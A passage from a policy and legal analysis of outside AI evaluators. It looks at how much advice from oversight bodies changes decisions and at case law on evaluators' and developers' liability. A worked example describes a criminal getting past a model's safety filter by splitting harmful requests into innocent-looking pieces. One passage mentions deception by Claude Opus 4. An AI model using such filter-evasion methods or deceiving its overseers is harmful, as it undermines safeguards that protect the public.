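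In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Director's office to cut its staff by about half, to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, and to end its contractor support. He argued that much of its work was redundant and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. The redundancy argument has some merit, since the services have their own test organisations, but Congress wanted a second opinion because the services might judge their own programmes too leniently. The office's legal duty to report remained in place after the cuts.

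There seems to be no published count of how often the Pentagon changes a programme because of the Director's findings. Such a count would be difficult to make because much of the evidence is classified and contractors constantly modify weapons anyway.

### An ethics committee for police AI

The West Midlands Police Ethics Committee is closer to AI evaluation, because it advises an organisation on systems that the organisation builds and wants to use. Under its *Terms of Reference* (2019), the committee advises the Chief Constable, who runs the force, and the Police and Crime Commissioner, whom the public elects to oversee it. The committee meets about four times a year and has no budget or powers of its own.

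Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues (2024) studied the committee's influence in *Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing*, using 26 interviews, the committee's minutes and a technical inspection of two tools. Marion Oswald has chaired the committee since it began, so she is partly studying her own work, but the paper quotes police staff who think the committee has too much influence as well as members who doubt that it has enough.

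The clearest example concerns a model meant to predict who would commit a gun or knife offence in the next two years. Its developers reported an accuracy of 54% for the West Midlands, and the committee repeatedly told them this wasn't good enough. The developers later found an error in the code, and the true accuracy was much lower. A police interviewee said they shelved the project "partly" because of the committee. The error alone might have ended the project, but the committee had objected before anyone knew about it.

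The committee also objected to using stop-and-search records in a tool that scores the risk posed by known offenders. Police search some groups far more than others, so a record of a search that found nothing may reflect police behaviour more than the person's. The project's papers confirm that the force removed those records. One police interviewee said the change did not make the tool less accurate.

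Police staff disagreed about how strong the committee's influence should be. One could not recall simply ignoring any of its recommendations. Another complained that finished tools sat unused because staff were waiting for the committee's permission, which it has no power to give. If that is right, the committee had acquired something close to a veto in practice, probably because staff did not want to proceed against public criticism.

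Other evidence is less favourable. A committee member said that the police sometimes revised a project without fixing the problem the committee had raised. Another admitted there was a small chance that some projects had gone ahead without anyone telling the committee. Oswald and colleagues found that no public document systematically records whether the police followed the advice on each project, so nobody can calculate how often they did. They also found that the committee chose its recommendations from a fixed list and sometimes gave no reasons, which left the police to work out from the minutes what they had done wrong.

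The police have sometimes answered in detail, however. The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner (2020) published point-by-point replies to members' comments on one project. When a member asked for legal advice from outside the force, the reply was that the police's own lawyers had already advised, that there was no known precedent for asking anyone else, and that it was unclear what a second opinion would add. The refusal may be a poor one, but readers can see both the request and the reason it was refused. METR's exchange with Anthropic over its sabotage risk report is one of the few comparable documents in frontier AI.

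The committee, now called the West Midlands Police Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel, claims further successes in its annual report for 2024/25. The force was introducing a chatbot to answer calls to 101, the non-emergency number. After the panel raised concerns, the force arranged for callers to be told that they were talking to a machine and gave them a way to reach a person instead. The only account of why the force made these changes comes from the panel.

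### Why agreement is not influence

An adviser and a decision-maker who look at the same evidence will often reach the same conclusion without influencing each other. Suppose that an FDA committee and the FDA's own staff each study a drug separately, and that each reaches the verdict the evidence favours 93% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, they will agree in

0.93² + 0.07² ≈ 87%

of cases. The real figure for new drugs, a year after the vote, was 86%. So the FDA's record is what one would expect if it took its committees' advice very seriously, and also what one would expect if it never read the advice.

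Daval and colleagues point out other possibilities, including that advisers correctly predict what the agency is going to do and that the agency organises the meeting to get the answer it wants. The joint briefing document on aducanumab shows that the second is a realistic worry.

Other patterns in the data also leave it unclear how much the committees influence the FDA. Zhang and colleagues found that the FDA disagreed with its advisers more often when the vote was close. United committees may be more persuasive, or some drugs may be hard cases on which any two groups of experts will differ. For six drugs, a committee first voted against approval and later voted in favour, and the FDA approved all six after the second vote. The second votes may have influenced the agency, or new evidence may have persuaded both the committee and the agency.

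A decision-maker can disagree with advice without having ignored it. In 2019 an FDA advisory committee voted 8 to 5 to delay approval of selinexor, a cancer drug, until results from a larger trial were available. The FDA approved it anyway, partly because of confidential early data from that trial, according to MedCity News. Critics still thought the evidence was too weak, and one committee member argued that the agency should have waited until the data were public. Like the FDA in this case, AI developers often have internal results that their evaluators haven't seen. Those results can justify overruling an evaluator, but outsiders can't tell whether they do in a particular case.

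Agreement rates also do not measure how people change their work because they expect advice. Police data scientists in the West Midlands, for example, now anticipate the committee's concerns when they design a project.

The aducanumab investigators could reconstruct what the FDA intended at each stage because they had more than 500,000 pages of documents from the agency and Biogen. Interviews with West Midlands police staff, who could describe how their plans had changed, provide weaker evidence of intentions. Outsiders have neither internal documents nor interviews like these for most AI releases. A developer could provide much of the missing information by writing down its planned release date and safeguards before an outside test starts, and publishing the note later with its final decision.

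### Advising a regulator and advising a company

The comparison with the FDA is limited because the FDA doesn't sell drugs. It doesn't directly lose money by refusing one, and it will take much of the blame if it approves a harmful one. An AI evaluator usually advises the company that will profit from the release. In the earlier decision model, a regulator may be close to the point where a warning changes its decision, while a developer that bears little of the harm may be far from it.

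A closer parallel to the AI evaluator is the independent committee that monitored Biogen's trials of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug. Biogen followed the committee's assessment and stopped the trials, but within months it returned to seek approval for the drug, which it estimated could earn up to $18 billion a year. Some of its staff were uneasy when the FDA proposed to approve the drug for everyone with Alzheimer's, a much wider group than the trials had covered, but internal documents recorded "NO plan to push back". Biogen asked for a narrower label only after the drug had gone on sale and drawn public criticism.

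The police are a better match in one way, since they want to use the systems they ask the committee about. But they don't sell those systems, and they answer to an elected commissioner whose office also runs the committee's administration. Oswald and colleagues concluded that such a committee succeeds only if the Chief Constable and the commissioner visibly support it. An AI company's chief executive could provide similar support, but because of competitors and investors would have stronger reasons to withdraw it than a Chief Constable has.

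It is also unfair to compare the 14% response rate for AI companies directly with the 80% or more in medicine and transport. Most FDA votes are favourable, so following them means giving a company what it wants, whereas the Belfer Center's 14% covers only serious adverse findings. Of the 1,120 findings that the researchers collected, 909 were not adverse. Counting these as advice to carry on, which the companies followed, and adding the 25 documented responses to the 179 serious findings would give AI companies a compliance rate of 86%, the same as the FDA's for new drugs. That figure would be useless, but it shows that a high rate of agreement can come mostly from advice that requires no change.

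A fairer comparison uses only unwelcome advice. One year after negative votes on new drugs, the FDA had followed 88% of them, but by 2022 that share had fallen to 67%. After 12 of 27 safety votes, it did not take a recommended safety action within a year. The railway regulator had acted on 6% of the recommendations it received from the NTSB. Public bodies with no product to sell can also fail to follow unwelcome advice, so the AI companies' record may be less unusual than it looks.

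Some of the arrangements in these sectors would work for AI evaluators that cannot block a release. The Belfer Center researchers, who compare AI evaluators with oversight bodies in five other industries, recommend formal mechanisms for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up. The NTSB's system is probably the easiest to copy. An AI evaluator could number its recommendations, ask the developer to answer each within 90 days, and publish whether it found the answer acceptable. If the details would help an attacker, it could publish only how many recommendations were open, closed or refused.

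The main obstacle is that an AI evaluator would have to negotiate with the developer for the right to keep such a list, whereas the NTSB doesn't need anyone's permission to investigate an accident or publish its advice. A developer that disliked the list could choose another evaluator, much as the FDA can decline to call a committee. A law could remove this choice by requiring the evaluation and the reply. However, the cuts to the Pentagon's test office show that even when the law requires advice, there may not be enough staff to produce it.

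A register would make inaction much easier to see, but it wouldn't force a reluctant company to act. The NTSB's register hasn't forced the railway regulator to act either. The journalists who examined that regulator could start from a list of 81 recommendations, whereas the Belfer Center team had to compile its own.

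## Court decisions on evaluators, disclaimers and reliance

No court seems to have ruled yet on whether somebody harmed by a frontier AI system can sue the outside evaluators who tested it. A judge in such a case will have to reason from decisions about other people who report on things they did not make, such as bankers, surveyors, testing laboratories and ship inspectors. The claim would usually be for negligence, which requires the person suing to show that the evaluator owed them a duty of care and was careless, and that its carelessness caused the harm. A mistaken finding isn't enough, because even a careful test can miss something.

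Courts are stricter about claims for lost money than about claims for injuries. If a bank buys a model because testers praised its security and then has to replace it, the bank has lost money, but nobody is hurt and no property is damaged. One published report could cause thousands of strangers to lose money this way, so courts let only a few of them sue. Disclaimers are also less effective against injury claims.

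### A bank reference and a company audit

In the leading English case on careless advice, the advertising agency Hedley Byrne had placed orders for a client on terms that made the agency liable for the cost. The agency had its own bank ask the client's bank, Heller & Partners, about the client's finances. Heller gave favourable references but stipulated that they were "without responsibility". The agency relied on them and lost a substantial sum, according to isurv's *Hedley Byrne & Co Ltd v Heller & Partners Ltd*.

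In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that an adviser can owe a duty of care to someone it has no contract with, if it accepts responsibility for the advice and knows that the person will rely on it. Heller, the bank that had given a credit reference, still won because its disclaimer showed that it accepted no responsibility. *Absence of Negligence in Hedley Byrne v Heller* points out that the inquirers had themselves asked for the reference on that basis, as was normal for such references.

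AISI gives developers free feedback but disclaims its accuracy, so a developer that receives it is in much the same position as Hedley Byrne, which lost its claim. If the feedback is wrong and the developer loses money on a failed release, a claim against AISI would probably fail too.

Whoever writes a published report may owe no duty of care to someone who relies on it. Caparo, an investor, bought shares in the electronics company Fidelity and then took it over. It alleged that the auditors had carelessly approved accounts that showed a profit when Fidelity had made a loss. In 1990 the House of Lords ruled that even if this was true, the auditors owed Caparo no duty of care. The law requires an audit so that shareholders can jointly supervise the directors, and the auditors had not written their report to help anyone decide whether to buy shares.

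The Caparo decision is also the source of a three-part test for a duty of care. The harm must be foreseeable, the relationship between the parties must be close enough ("proximity"), and it must be fair, just and reasonable to impose the duty. Since 2018 the UK Supreme Court has told judges to start from comparable decided cases and to weigh fairness separately only in new situations. AI evaluation is probably new enough that a court would apply all three parts of the test.

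A hospital that finds an evaluator's results in a system card looks more like the investor in *Caparo* than the advertising agency in *Hedley Byrne*. Its claim would be much stronger if the evaluator had sent it the report, knowing that the hospital was about to choose a model.

### When English law overrides a disclaimer

A house buyer named Smith won her claim, unlike Hedley Byrne. Her mortgage lender wanted the house valued first, so she paid the lender for a valuation and it hired the surveyors Eric S Bush. The surveyor reported that the house needed no essential repairs, but somebody had removed the lower part of a chimney and left the rest without proper support. About 18 months later, bricks fell through the roof. Both the mortgage form and the report disclaimed responsibility to the buyer.

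In 1955 a judge called a comparable claim against a building society unheard of, according to a law report in Estates Gazette. By 1989, when the House of Lords decided Smith's case, surveyors knew that most buyers of modest houses relied on the lender's valuation and did not pay for another. The Lords held that the surveyors owed Smith a duty of care.

They also refused to let the surveyors rely on the disclaimer, because of the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977. The Act covers notices as well as contracts, and its main limits are simple:

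- A business cannot exclude its liability for death or personal injury that results from its negligence.
- It can exclude liability for other losses only if this is reasonable.

The surveyors argued that their disclaimer had stopped any duty from arising, so there was no liability for the Act to preserve. The Lords rejected this. A court has to ask whether the duty would have existed without the disclaimer. Otherwise, any business could avoid the Act by rewording its notice.

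To decide whether the disclaimers were reasonable, the Lords considered whether the two sides had equal bargaining power, whether Smith could realistically have got advice elsewhere, how hard the task was, and who could more easily bear or insure the loss. All four factors favoured holding the surveyors liable. The difficulty of the task would instead favour an AI evaluator, because a surveyor can see whether a chimney has support, whereas AISI doubts that outside tests can yet show an AI system to be safe. An evaluator's disclaimer of liability for financial loss is therefore more likely to be reasonable, especially against a bank with its own specialists.

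The Act treats a government department's activities as a business, so AISI isn't exempt just because it is a public body. A separate law, the Consumer Rights Act 2015, has governed notices to consumers since October 2015 and has a similar ban on excluding liability for injury.

Disclaimers of liability for financial loss still often work in England. In *McCullagh v Lane Fox & Partners Ltd*, reported in Estates Gazette, a buyer sued estate agents for misstating the size of a garden. He already had sales particulars containing a disclaimer, so he knew the agents accepted no responsibility. The Court of Appeal held that they owed him no duty and that the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 did not help him. A buyer can also check the size of a garden much more easily than the inside of a chimney.

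### Section 552 and the Australian rating agency

American courts often start from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of the law that binds only the courts that adopt it. Section 552 covers people who, in the course of their business, carelessly supply false information to guide others in business transactions. They are liable for money losses only to a limited group whom they mean to guide, or whom they know the recipient means to guide, and only if the loss comes from the kind of transaction they had in mind.

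Consumers who read a label usually fall outside that group. The law firm Severson & Werson describes a California claim over an allegedly false certification that poultry was humanely raised. The buyer suffered no physical injury, so she could not use the more generous rule for endorsements of dangerous products, and the limits of section 552 applied to her claim.

Among the financial cases, the Australian decision in ABN AMRO v Bathurst is the most worrying for evaluators. In 2006 the rating agency Standard & Poor's (S&P) gave its highest rating, AAA, to a complicated investment that the bank ABN Amro had arranged. Local councils in New South Wales bought it through a financial company and lost most of their money in the financial crisis. Three appeal judges unanimously held that S&P had breached a duty of care to the investors and misled them, according to Jones Day's *Rating Agency Liability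 to Investors Upheld by Australian Federal Court of Appeals* (2014).

S&P had no contract with the investors. *Liability of Credit Rating Agencies Confirmed by Federal Court on Appeal*, from the UNSW Centre for Law, Markets and Regulation, explains that S&P owed them a duty essentially because it knew potential investors would rely on its opinion. The rating was meant to guide people deciding whether to buy, whereas Caparo had used an audit for a purpose the auditors never intended.

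S&P disclaimed liability for losses from reliance on its rating. According to Mondaq's *Rating Agency's Duty of Care to Investors Upheld in Australia*, the court held that the disclaimers did not cover the rating's implicit statement that S&P had reasonable grounds for it and had taken reasonable care. That statement was false because, among other failings, S&P had used ABN Amro's figure for how much the market would fluctuate instead of working out its own.

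The court criticised S&P's unreasonable process, according to UNSW Centre for Law, Markets and Regulation's *Federal Court Awards Damages in Decision Against Credit Rating Agency*, so the ruling doesn't make an agency liable merely because a rating turns out wrong. The claim would also be much harder for sophisticated investors who can assess the risk or pay someone to do it, as CMS's *Australian court confirms rating agency owed duty of care to investors* points out.

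AI evaluators also make implicit statements when they publish a conclusion. But when METR reported on GPT-5.6 Sol, it told readers which evidence came from OpenAI and that its own main measurement wasn't robust. Specific disclosures like these should protect an evaluator better than S&P's general disclaimers did, because readers can see how good the grounds for the conclusion are.

### Testing laboratories and product seals

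For physical harm, the Restatement has a broader rule in section 324A. It applies to someone who provides a service to another, paid or unpaid, and should recognise that the service is necessary to protect third parties. If careless work leads to physical harm, a third party can sue on any of three grounds:

- The carelessness increased the risk of the harm.
- The defendant had taken over a duty that its client owed to the third party.
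- The client or the third party relied on the work.

The injured person therefore need not have read the evaluator's report. It can be enough that the developer relied on it.

In 1963 a fire extinguisher exploded in Virginia and injured Allen Hempstead, who was helping put out a fire at the apartment building where he worked. Underwriters' Laboratories (UL), a non-profit testing company, had listed the extinguisher as meeting its standards. The label included the words "Tested 500 pounds" and "Inspected". The county's fire code let the county fire official accept UL's listing as proof that an extinguisher was suitable.

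In *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher Corporation* (1967), UL asked the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware for judgment without a trial, arguing that it had neither made nor sold the extinguisher and had no contract with Hempstead. The judge refused. He found no earlier decision on a testing company's liability, in Virginia or apparently anywhere else, and predicted that a Virginia court would apply section 324A. For the ruling, he assumed without deciding that UL had approved the design carelessly.

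The judge reasoned that careless approval had increased the risk compared with careful approval. Many later courts have instead compared careless work with no work at all, which favors evaluators more. If a developer would have released a model without any test, a test that misses a danger may leave the public no worse off.

UL won a later case because it had never tested for the kind of harm involved. Raymond Dekens repaired small appliances for more than 35 years and died in 1999 with a cancer caused by asbestos. His family argued that UL had certified the appliances as safe. UL replied that it had tested them for fire, electric shock and accident hazards such as sharp edges, but never for medical risks. In *Dekens v. Underwriters Laboratories Inc* (2003), the California Court of Appeal agreed that UL had not undertaken to protect Dekens from cancer, and dismissed the claim without considering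 the three grounds in section 324A.

The family's evidence against UL included its standards, which allowed asbestos insulation in some microwave ovens, and its website, which referred to testing for "public safety". UL had also considered a test for asbestos escaping from hair dryers, but decided against it because it could not judge what the results would mean for health. It proposed instead to prohibit asbestos that might escape. The court held that none of this amounted to a promise of medical safety.

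A seal of approval can lead to liability more easily, because its purpose is to persuade people to buy. In 1966 a woman named Hanberry bought shoes that carried the *Good Housekeeping* seal, slipped on her vinyl floor the same day and injured herself badly. She alleged that Hearst, the magazine's publisher, had tested the shoes carelessly or not at all, and had received money for the advertising and the use of its seal.

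In *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp* (1969), Hanberry sued Hearst over an injury she blamed on shoes that carried its seal. The California Court of Appeal allowed her claim for negligent misrepresentation to proceed. It held that Hearst had "loaned its reputation" to the shoes for its own gain and so had to take ordinary care. The seal promised only a replacement or refund, but this did not limit Hearst's liability for an injury. The court rejected her claims for breach of warranty and strict liability, which don't require proof of carelessness, because Hearst had never claimed to examine each pair of shoes.

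Later judges have kept the rule narrow. In *Walters v. Seventeen Magazine* (1987), the California Court of Appeal rejected a claim against a magazine that had not endorsed the advertised product. The court said the Hearst decision was still the only reported California case to hold a publisher liable for a product advertised in its magazine. METR and AISI also differ from Hearst in that neither sells a seal. An evaluator that took a fee and let a developer advertise its approval would be much more like Hearst.

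### Inspectors of ships, aircraft and water

English judges look closely at how much control an inspector has. In 1986 a loaded cargo ship, the Nicholas H, developed cracks in its hull and anchored off Puerto Rico. A surveyor from Nippon Kaiji Kyokai, one of the societies that classify ships as fit for sea, recommended permanent repairs. The owners objected because they would have had to unload the cargo and put the ship in dry dock. The surveyor then changed his recommendation and accepted temporary repairs. The ship sailed that day, its new welding cracked the next day, and it sank a week after sailing, without loss of life.

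The cargo owners sued the society for the part of their loss they could not recover from the shipowner. The House of Lords ruled against them by four to one, even assuming that the surveyor had been careless. *Marc Rich and Co Ag and Others v Bishop Rock Marine Co Ltd* summarises the majority's reasons. The cargo owners had relied on the shipowner and had no contact with the society, and there was no suggestion that they even knew of the survey. The majority also worried that a new duty would upset the international rules that divide losses at sea between cargo owners and shipowners.

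In his dissent in the House of Lords case *Marc Rich & Co AG v Bishop Rock Marine Co Ltd* (1995), Lord Lloyd considered the influence of a ship surveyor's non-binding advice. The surveyor could not physically stop the ship from leaving, but Lord Lloyd agreed with the trial judge that the advice was very likely to decide the matter, since ignoring it would have damaged the owner's insurance and other business arrangements. AI developers can ignore most advice without such consequences. If insurers or large customers began to insist on a favourable report, an evaluator's position would become more like the surveyor's.

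Three years later, a passenger had more success against inspectors. He was injured when a light aircraft crashed on a test flight, allegedly because the propeller did not match the gearbox. According to LawTeacher's *Perrett v Collins* (2019), he sued the pilot, the inspector who had certified the aircraft as airworthy, and the flying association that had issued its certificate of fitness. The Court of Appeal held that the inspector and the association owed him a duty of care. Unlike the cargo owners, he had suffered a personal injury, and the aircraft could not lawfully have flown without the certificate.

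The British Geological Survey had no such power in Bangladesh, where aid organisations had installed more than four million shallow wells to replace dirty surface water. In 1992 it reported on a sample of these wells without having tested the water for arsenic, which almost nobody did at the time. Tens of millions of people turned out to be at risk from arsenic. A villager named Sutradhar, who had drunk contaminated water, argued that the report had led the health authorities to think the water was safe.

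In 2006 the House of Lords called the claim in *Sutradhar v Natural Environment Research Council* hopeless. Nobody had asked the surveyors to check whether the water was fit to drink, and they did not run the wells. According to a summary of the judgment by InforMEA, a United Nations information service on environmental law, their report named the elements they had tested for and did not mention arsenic, so no reader could suppose they had looked for it. One of the judges stressed that the report "did not purport to be a certificate" that the water was drinkable.

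The omission looks more harmful to someone who doesn't know what a complete test would include. *Poisoned Wells* (2005), which discusses the earlier appeal, points out that the researchers failed to tell the Bangladeshi authorities that their tests did not cover arsenic. Both accounts can be right, since the surveyors listed what they had tested for but did not warn readers that arsenic was missing. The list was enough to win the case, but a line stating "we did not test for arsenic" would have been far more useful to the authorities.

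The surveyors' lack of control also helped them. They could not close a well, whereas the aircraft inspector in Perrett could prevent a dangerous flight by refusing a certificate. METR and AISI can't stop a release either, because their advice is non-binding, and this gives them some protection in English law. If a government made an evaluator's approval compulsory, the evaluator would lose much of that protection unless the government also granted it immunity.

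Even compulsory certification doesn't settle whether an evaluator is liable in the European Union. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, assessed the quality system of PIP, a French manufacturer that could not sell its breast implants in the EU without such an assessment. PIP secretly used industrial silicone in the implants. TÜV announced its visits in advance and did not examine PIP's business records or order tests of the implants. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV for €40,000.

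In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that certifiers of medical devices had no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or examine business records. But once they had evidence that an implant might break the rules, they had to take all the steps necessary to investigate. The court also held that national law would decide whether a careless certifier must compensate patients, even though the EU's rules on medical devices were meant to protect them. Schmitt lost in Germany, but in 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal held TÜV liable to other patients. An AI evaluator that works across Europe could likewise be liable in one country but not in another for the same test.

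### Protection for American government testers

Anyone suing CAISI faces an extra obstacle, because people can sue the US government only where Congress has consented. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows many negligence claims but excludes those based on "discretionary functions", meaning choices officials make on policy grounds.

The Supreme Court applied this exclusion to safety inspections in 1984, in a case known as Varig, after the airline. A fire in the lavatory of a Boeing 707 had killed 124 people near Paris. The airline and the victims' families argued that the US aviation authority had certified the aircraft without properly checking whether it met the fire rules. The court rejected the claims because the authority's decision to leave most checks to manufacturers and spot-check their work was a policy choice about how to use limited staff.

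Four years later, in Berkovitz, the court limited the protection. A baby had caught polio from an oral vaccine. His family alleged that officials had licensed the vaccine without first receiving test data that the rules required, and had released a batch that did not meet safety standards. The court unanimously let the case continue, because an official has no discretion to break a specific, mandatory rule.

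CAISI's tests look more like the spot checks in Varig. CAISI works under voluntary agreements, and no statute specifies which tests it must run, so a court would probably treat its choice of tests as discretionary. If Congress made specific tests compulsory, an agency that skipped one would lose this defence. A technical error, such as misreading a computer log, is harder to classify because it involves no specific rule but isn't much of a policy choice either.

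The Act also excludes claims that arise from misrepresentation, including careless misrepresentation. In 1961 the Supreme Court applied this exclusion to reject a claim by the buyers of a house who had relied on a federal agency's faulty appraisal. Smith had won in England on similar facts. A court would therefore probably reject a claim by a bank that lost money by trusting a CAISI report, even if the bank met every condition of section 552. Private evaluators such as METR have neither of these protections.

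### A worked example: tested for hacking, sued over a toxin

Suppose a non-profit evaluator finds that a new model gives attackers little help with hacking. In its published report, the evaluator lists the tests, states that it did not examine biological risks, and disclaims liability for any use of the results. The developer releases the model, and a criminal uses it to produce a toxin. One of the people he poisons sues the evaluator.

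The evaluator would probably win. In California it could rely on Dekens, because it had never undertaken to test for biological dangers. In England it could rely on Sutradhar, and its position would be stronger than the water surveyors' because it expressly told readers what it had left out.

In an injury claim, the description of the tests protects the evaluator. Its disclaimer of liability does very little, since the victim never agreed to it and, in England, a business can't exclude liability for injury caused by its negligence. An accurate list of what nobody tested is therefore more useful against such claims than the broad language a company's lawyers may prefer because it seems to cover everything.

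Small changes to the facts would make the claim stronger or move it to a different part of the law:

| Change to the facts | Closest decisions | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| The criminal attacks a hospital's computers and a patient dies | Hempstead, Perrett, Sutradhar | The list of tests no longer helps, and the dispute is about control, care and causation |
| The evaluator's summary calls the model "safe to release" | ABN AMRO, Dekens | The victim can argue that the evaluator took on more than cyber testing |
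| The evaluator sells the developer a seal for its advertisements | Hanberry | A duty to users who relied on the seal becomes much more likely, at least for the hazards it covers |
| A bank buys the model and loses only money | Caparo, section 552 | The claim is weak unless the evaluator knew that the bank would use the report for this purchase |

None of these decisions covers an evaluator that notices a model giving dangerous biological help during a cyber test and does not report it. Sutradhar is of limited use here because the water surveyors did not know about the arsenic. A judge might well be less forgiving of an evaluator that knew of a serious danger and did not report it.

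Even if the evaluator owed a duty and broke it, the victim would have to prove that a careful report would have prevented the harm. The evaluator could argue that outside advice has little influence and that the developer would have released the model anyway, citing the Belfer Center's low count of documented responses. The victim would reply that many fixes are private and that this developer had repaired faults before. The court would need the developer's internal records to settle the question, and could order the company to hand them over.

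### Whether evaluators should have immunity

Supporters of immunity argue that evaluators who fear lawsuits will write defensively. They may replace a clear warning with vague language or refuse to test the most dangerous models. The majority in *Marc Rich* noted that classification societies, which survey ships, work for the safety of lives and ships at sea, and similarly feared that liability would make them more defensive. Senior judges have also limited the duties of the police, partly to preserve officers' "freedom to exercise their judgment", as one judge put it in the House of Lords case *Chief Constable of The Hertfordshire Police v Van Colle*.

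This argument is stronger for frontier AI in one way, because a single model could cause enormous harm and many evaluators are small non-profits. A lawsuit could force an evaluator to close even if the evaluator eventually won, and the field has few of them.

Opponents reply that negligence law requires only reasonable care, so an honest evaluator that makes a reasonable mistake should not be liable. An evaluator that can't be sued has less reason to check its work, and few outsiders can check it instead. S&P gave its highest rating to an investment without doing a basic calculation of its own. The Gujarat audit trial also suggests that assessors are more honest when their errors have consequences for them.

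Immunity also leaves victims with fewer people to sue. After the Sutradhar ruling, the Mail & Guardian reported a critic's complaint that nobody was now responsible for the suffering of millions. The British Geological Survey argued that it had done only a minor survey and that the local authorities should have known the survey did not determine whether the water was safe. An AI developer and its evaluator could blame each other in the same way, though the evaluator's immunity would not stop a victim from suing the developer.

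Fears that liability will make inspectors defensive and insurance costly often rest on little evidence. Lord Lloyd pointed out that nobody in *Marc Rich* had shown what insurance would cost or whether shipowners would end up paying for it. The classification society did not ask for a general immunity.

The argument from frankness is much more convincing for warnings than for reassurance. An evaluator that advises against a release mainly risks a claim from the developer, and courts have been unsympathetic to such claims. In *Roofire Alarm Co. v. Underwriters' Laboratories, Inc* (1959), a fire-alarm manufacturer asked the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Tennessee to make Underwriters' Laboratories (UL) change a requirement that its device had failed. The judge declined, noting that the manufacturer had no right to UL's approval and could go to another laboratory. In the English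 case *Harris v Evans and Health and Safety Executive*, a safety inspector who had carelessly demanded too much of a bungee-jump operator was not liable to the business, because his duty was to the public.

A law could make this protection explicit for honest warnings with little risk to anyone's safety. It would also need to override contracts, because a developer could otherwise write a penalty or an indemnity into its access agreement. Reassuring reports deserve less protection, since careless reassurance puts the public at risk.

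Another weakness of the present rules is that they give evaluators a legal reason to test for fewer dangers and describe their work narrowly. Full liability would make this worse. UL escaped liability because it had not looked into asbestos. If it had introduced the hair-dryer test it was considering and run it badly, a victim would have had a stronger claim. A readable list of untested risks is useful, but if every evaluator avoids biology for fear of a lawsuit, the public will get no biological tests from them, however accurate their reports are.

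*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a compromise in which policymakers and developers would create "safe harbors", or limited protection from legal claims, for auditing and safety research done in good faith. Auditors would be protected only if they followed established best practices, and the safe harbors could not leave a "liability gap", in which an injured person has nobody to sue.

Such a rule would encourage careful work without requiring a small non-profit to insure against a catastrophe. But best practice in this field is still unsettled. SecureBio's test of GPT-6 Astra, for example, was far shorter than the evaluators' own standard, AEF-1, recommends. A strict safe harbour would deny protection to an evaluator that accepted such a short test, giving it a good reason to refuse. The developer could then release the model with one fewer outside test, unless the law also required it to give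 evaluators enough time.

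## The developer's liability and the laws that give advice legal weight

Somebody harmed by a frontier AI system will usually sue the developer, which decided to release the system and has more money than the evaluator. An outside report can help either side.

### What a warning can prove

In a negligence claim, the injured person has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care against a harm it could foresee. A written warning makes this much easier, because the developer can't easily argue that nobody expected the failure. The dispute is then mostly about what the developer did after reading the warning.

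A victim can use a report to show that the developer was warned, even if the report carries a disclaimer. The American rule against hearsay doesn't prevent this, because it covers only out-of-court statements offered as proof of what they say. The victim can offer the report just to show what the developer had read, and then prove the flaw with other evidence.

A warning also helps the victim's case against the developer when a criminal used the model to cause the harm. The developer will blame the criminal. Courts are less likely to accept that argument if the developer should have guarded against that very crime, and a report that described the attack in advance is good evidence that it should have.

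The warning can also increase the damages. Many American states allow punitive damages, which punish the defendant on top of compensating the victim. In California, the victim must prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence, and a conscious disregard for other people's safety can count as malice if the conduct is bad enough. If the defendant is a company, the victim must also show that an officer, director or senior manager took part in the conduct or approved it. A warning that reached the chief executive before the launch therefore puts the company at much greater risk than one that only an engineer read.

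In the best-known example, from 1981, the California Court of Appeal upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages against Ford after a Pinto caught fire in a collision, killing the driver and badly burning a passenger. Ford's own crash tests had shown that the fuel tank was vulnerable, and its managers knew of inexpensive fixes.

No court seems to have applied these rules to an outside evaluator's report on a frontier model. A warning wouldn't guarantee that the victim wins, because the developer may have had good reasons to reject it. If somebody sued Anthropic over deception by Claude Opus 4, for example, the company could cite its objections to Apollo's prompts and its later retraining of the model.

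### What a favourable report can prove

A developer that gave competent outsiders enough time and access, and got a good result, has useful evidence that it took reasonable care. The evaluators' report isn't conclusive, because a court will ask what they tested, whether the developer released the same model, and who chose the evaluators. A disclaimer like METR's on GPT-5.6 Sol would also make the report less convincing.

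A favourable report is also of little use to a company whose own staff had already found the flaw. The company can't claim that it reasonably relied on the report if its internal messages show that it knew about the flaw.

### A worked example: one release with two possible reports

Suppose a developer asks an outside evaluator to attack the filter that should stop its new model from helping hackers. The evaluator makes 100 attempts. Three months after release, a criminal gets past the filter and uses the model to shut down a hospital's network. A patient is injured when the equipment treating her stops, and she sues the developer for negligence.

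In one version of the story, 12 of the 100 attempts succeeded. The evaluator found that the filter missed harmful requests that an attacker had split into innocent-looking pieces, and it advised the developer to delay the release by two weeks to fix this. The developer released the model on schedule, and the criminal used the same method.

The patient has a strong case because she can show that the developer knew about the weakness, that it could foresee this kind of attack, and that an affordable precaution was available. If a senior manager had written that the launch date mattered more than the filter, the patient could also ask for punitive damages. The developer would need evidence of a good reason to go ahead, such as a separate monitoring system that it reasonably expected to catch split requests.

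The same warning would help the developer if it had taken the two weeks and asked the evaluator to test the repair. A criminal might still have found another way in, but the developer could show that it had looked for weaknesses and fixed the one it found.

In the other version, all 100 attempts failed, the evaluator reported this, and the criminal later used a method nobody had tried. The developer can argue that it hired experts and had no sign of trouble. The patient can reply that the test was too small. A filter that lets through one in every 100 attempts would pass such a test about 37% of the time, and criminals can make thousands of attempts. She might also show that the developer allowed only four days for testing. The developer would have a much better chance of winning than in the first version, but it could still lose.

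### Why a company might avoid written warnings

The example gives a developer a reason to want fewer warnings on paper. Each of the obvious ways to achieve this has a cost.

The developer could narrow the test by asking the evaluator to try only simple attacks. The report then won't mention split requests, but it will be weaker evidence that the developer took care, and the victim can ask why the developer left out such an obvious method.

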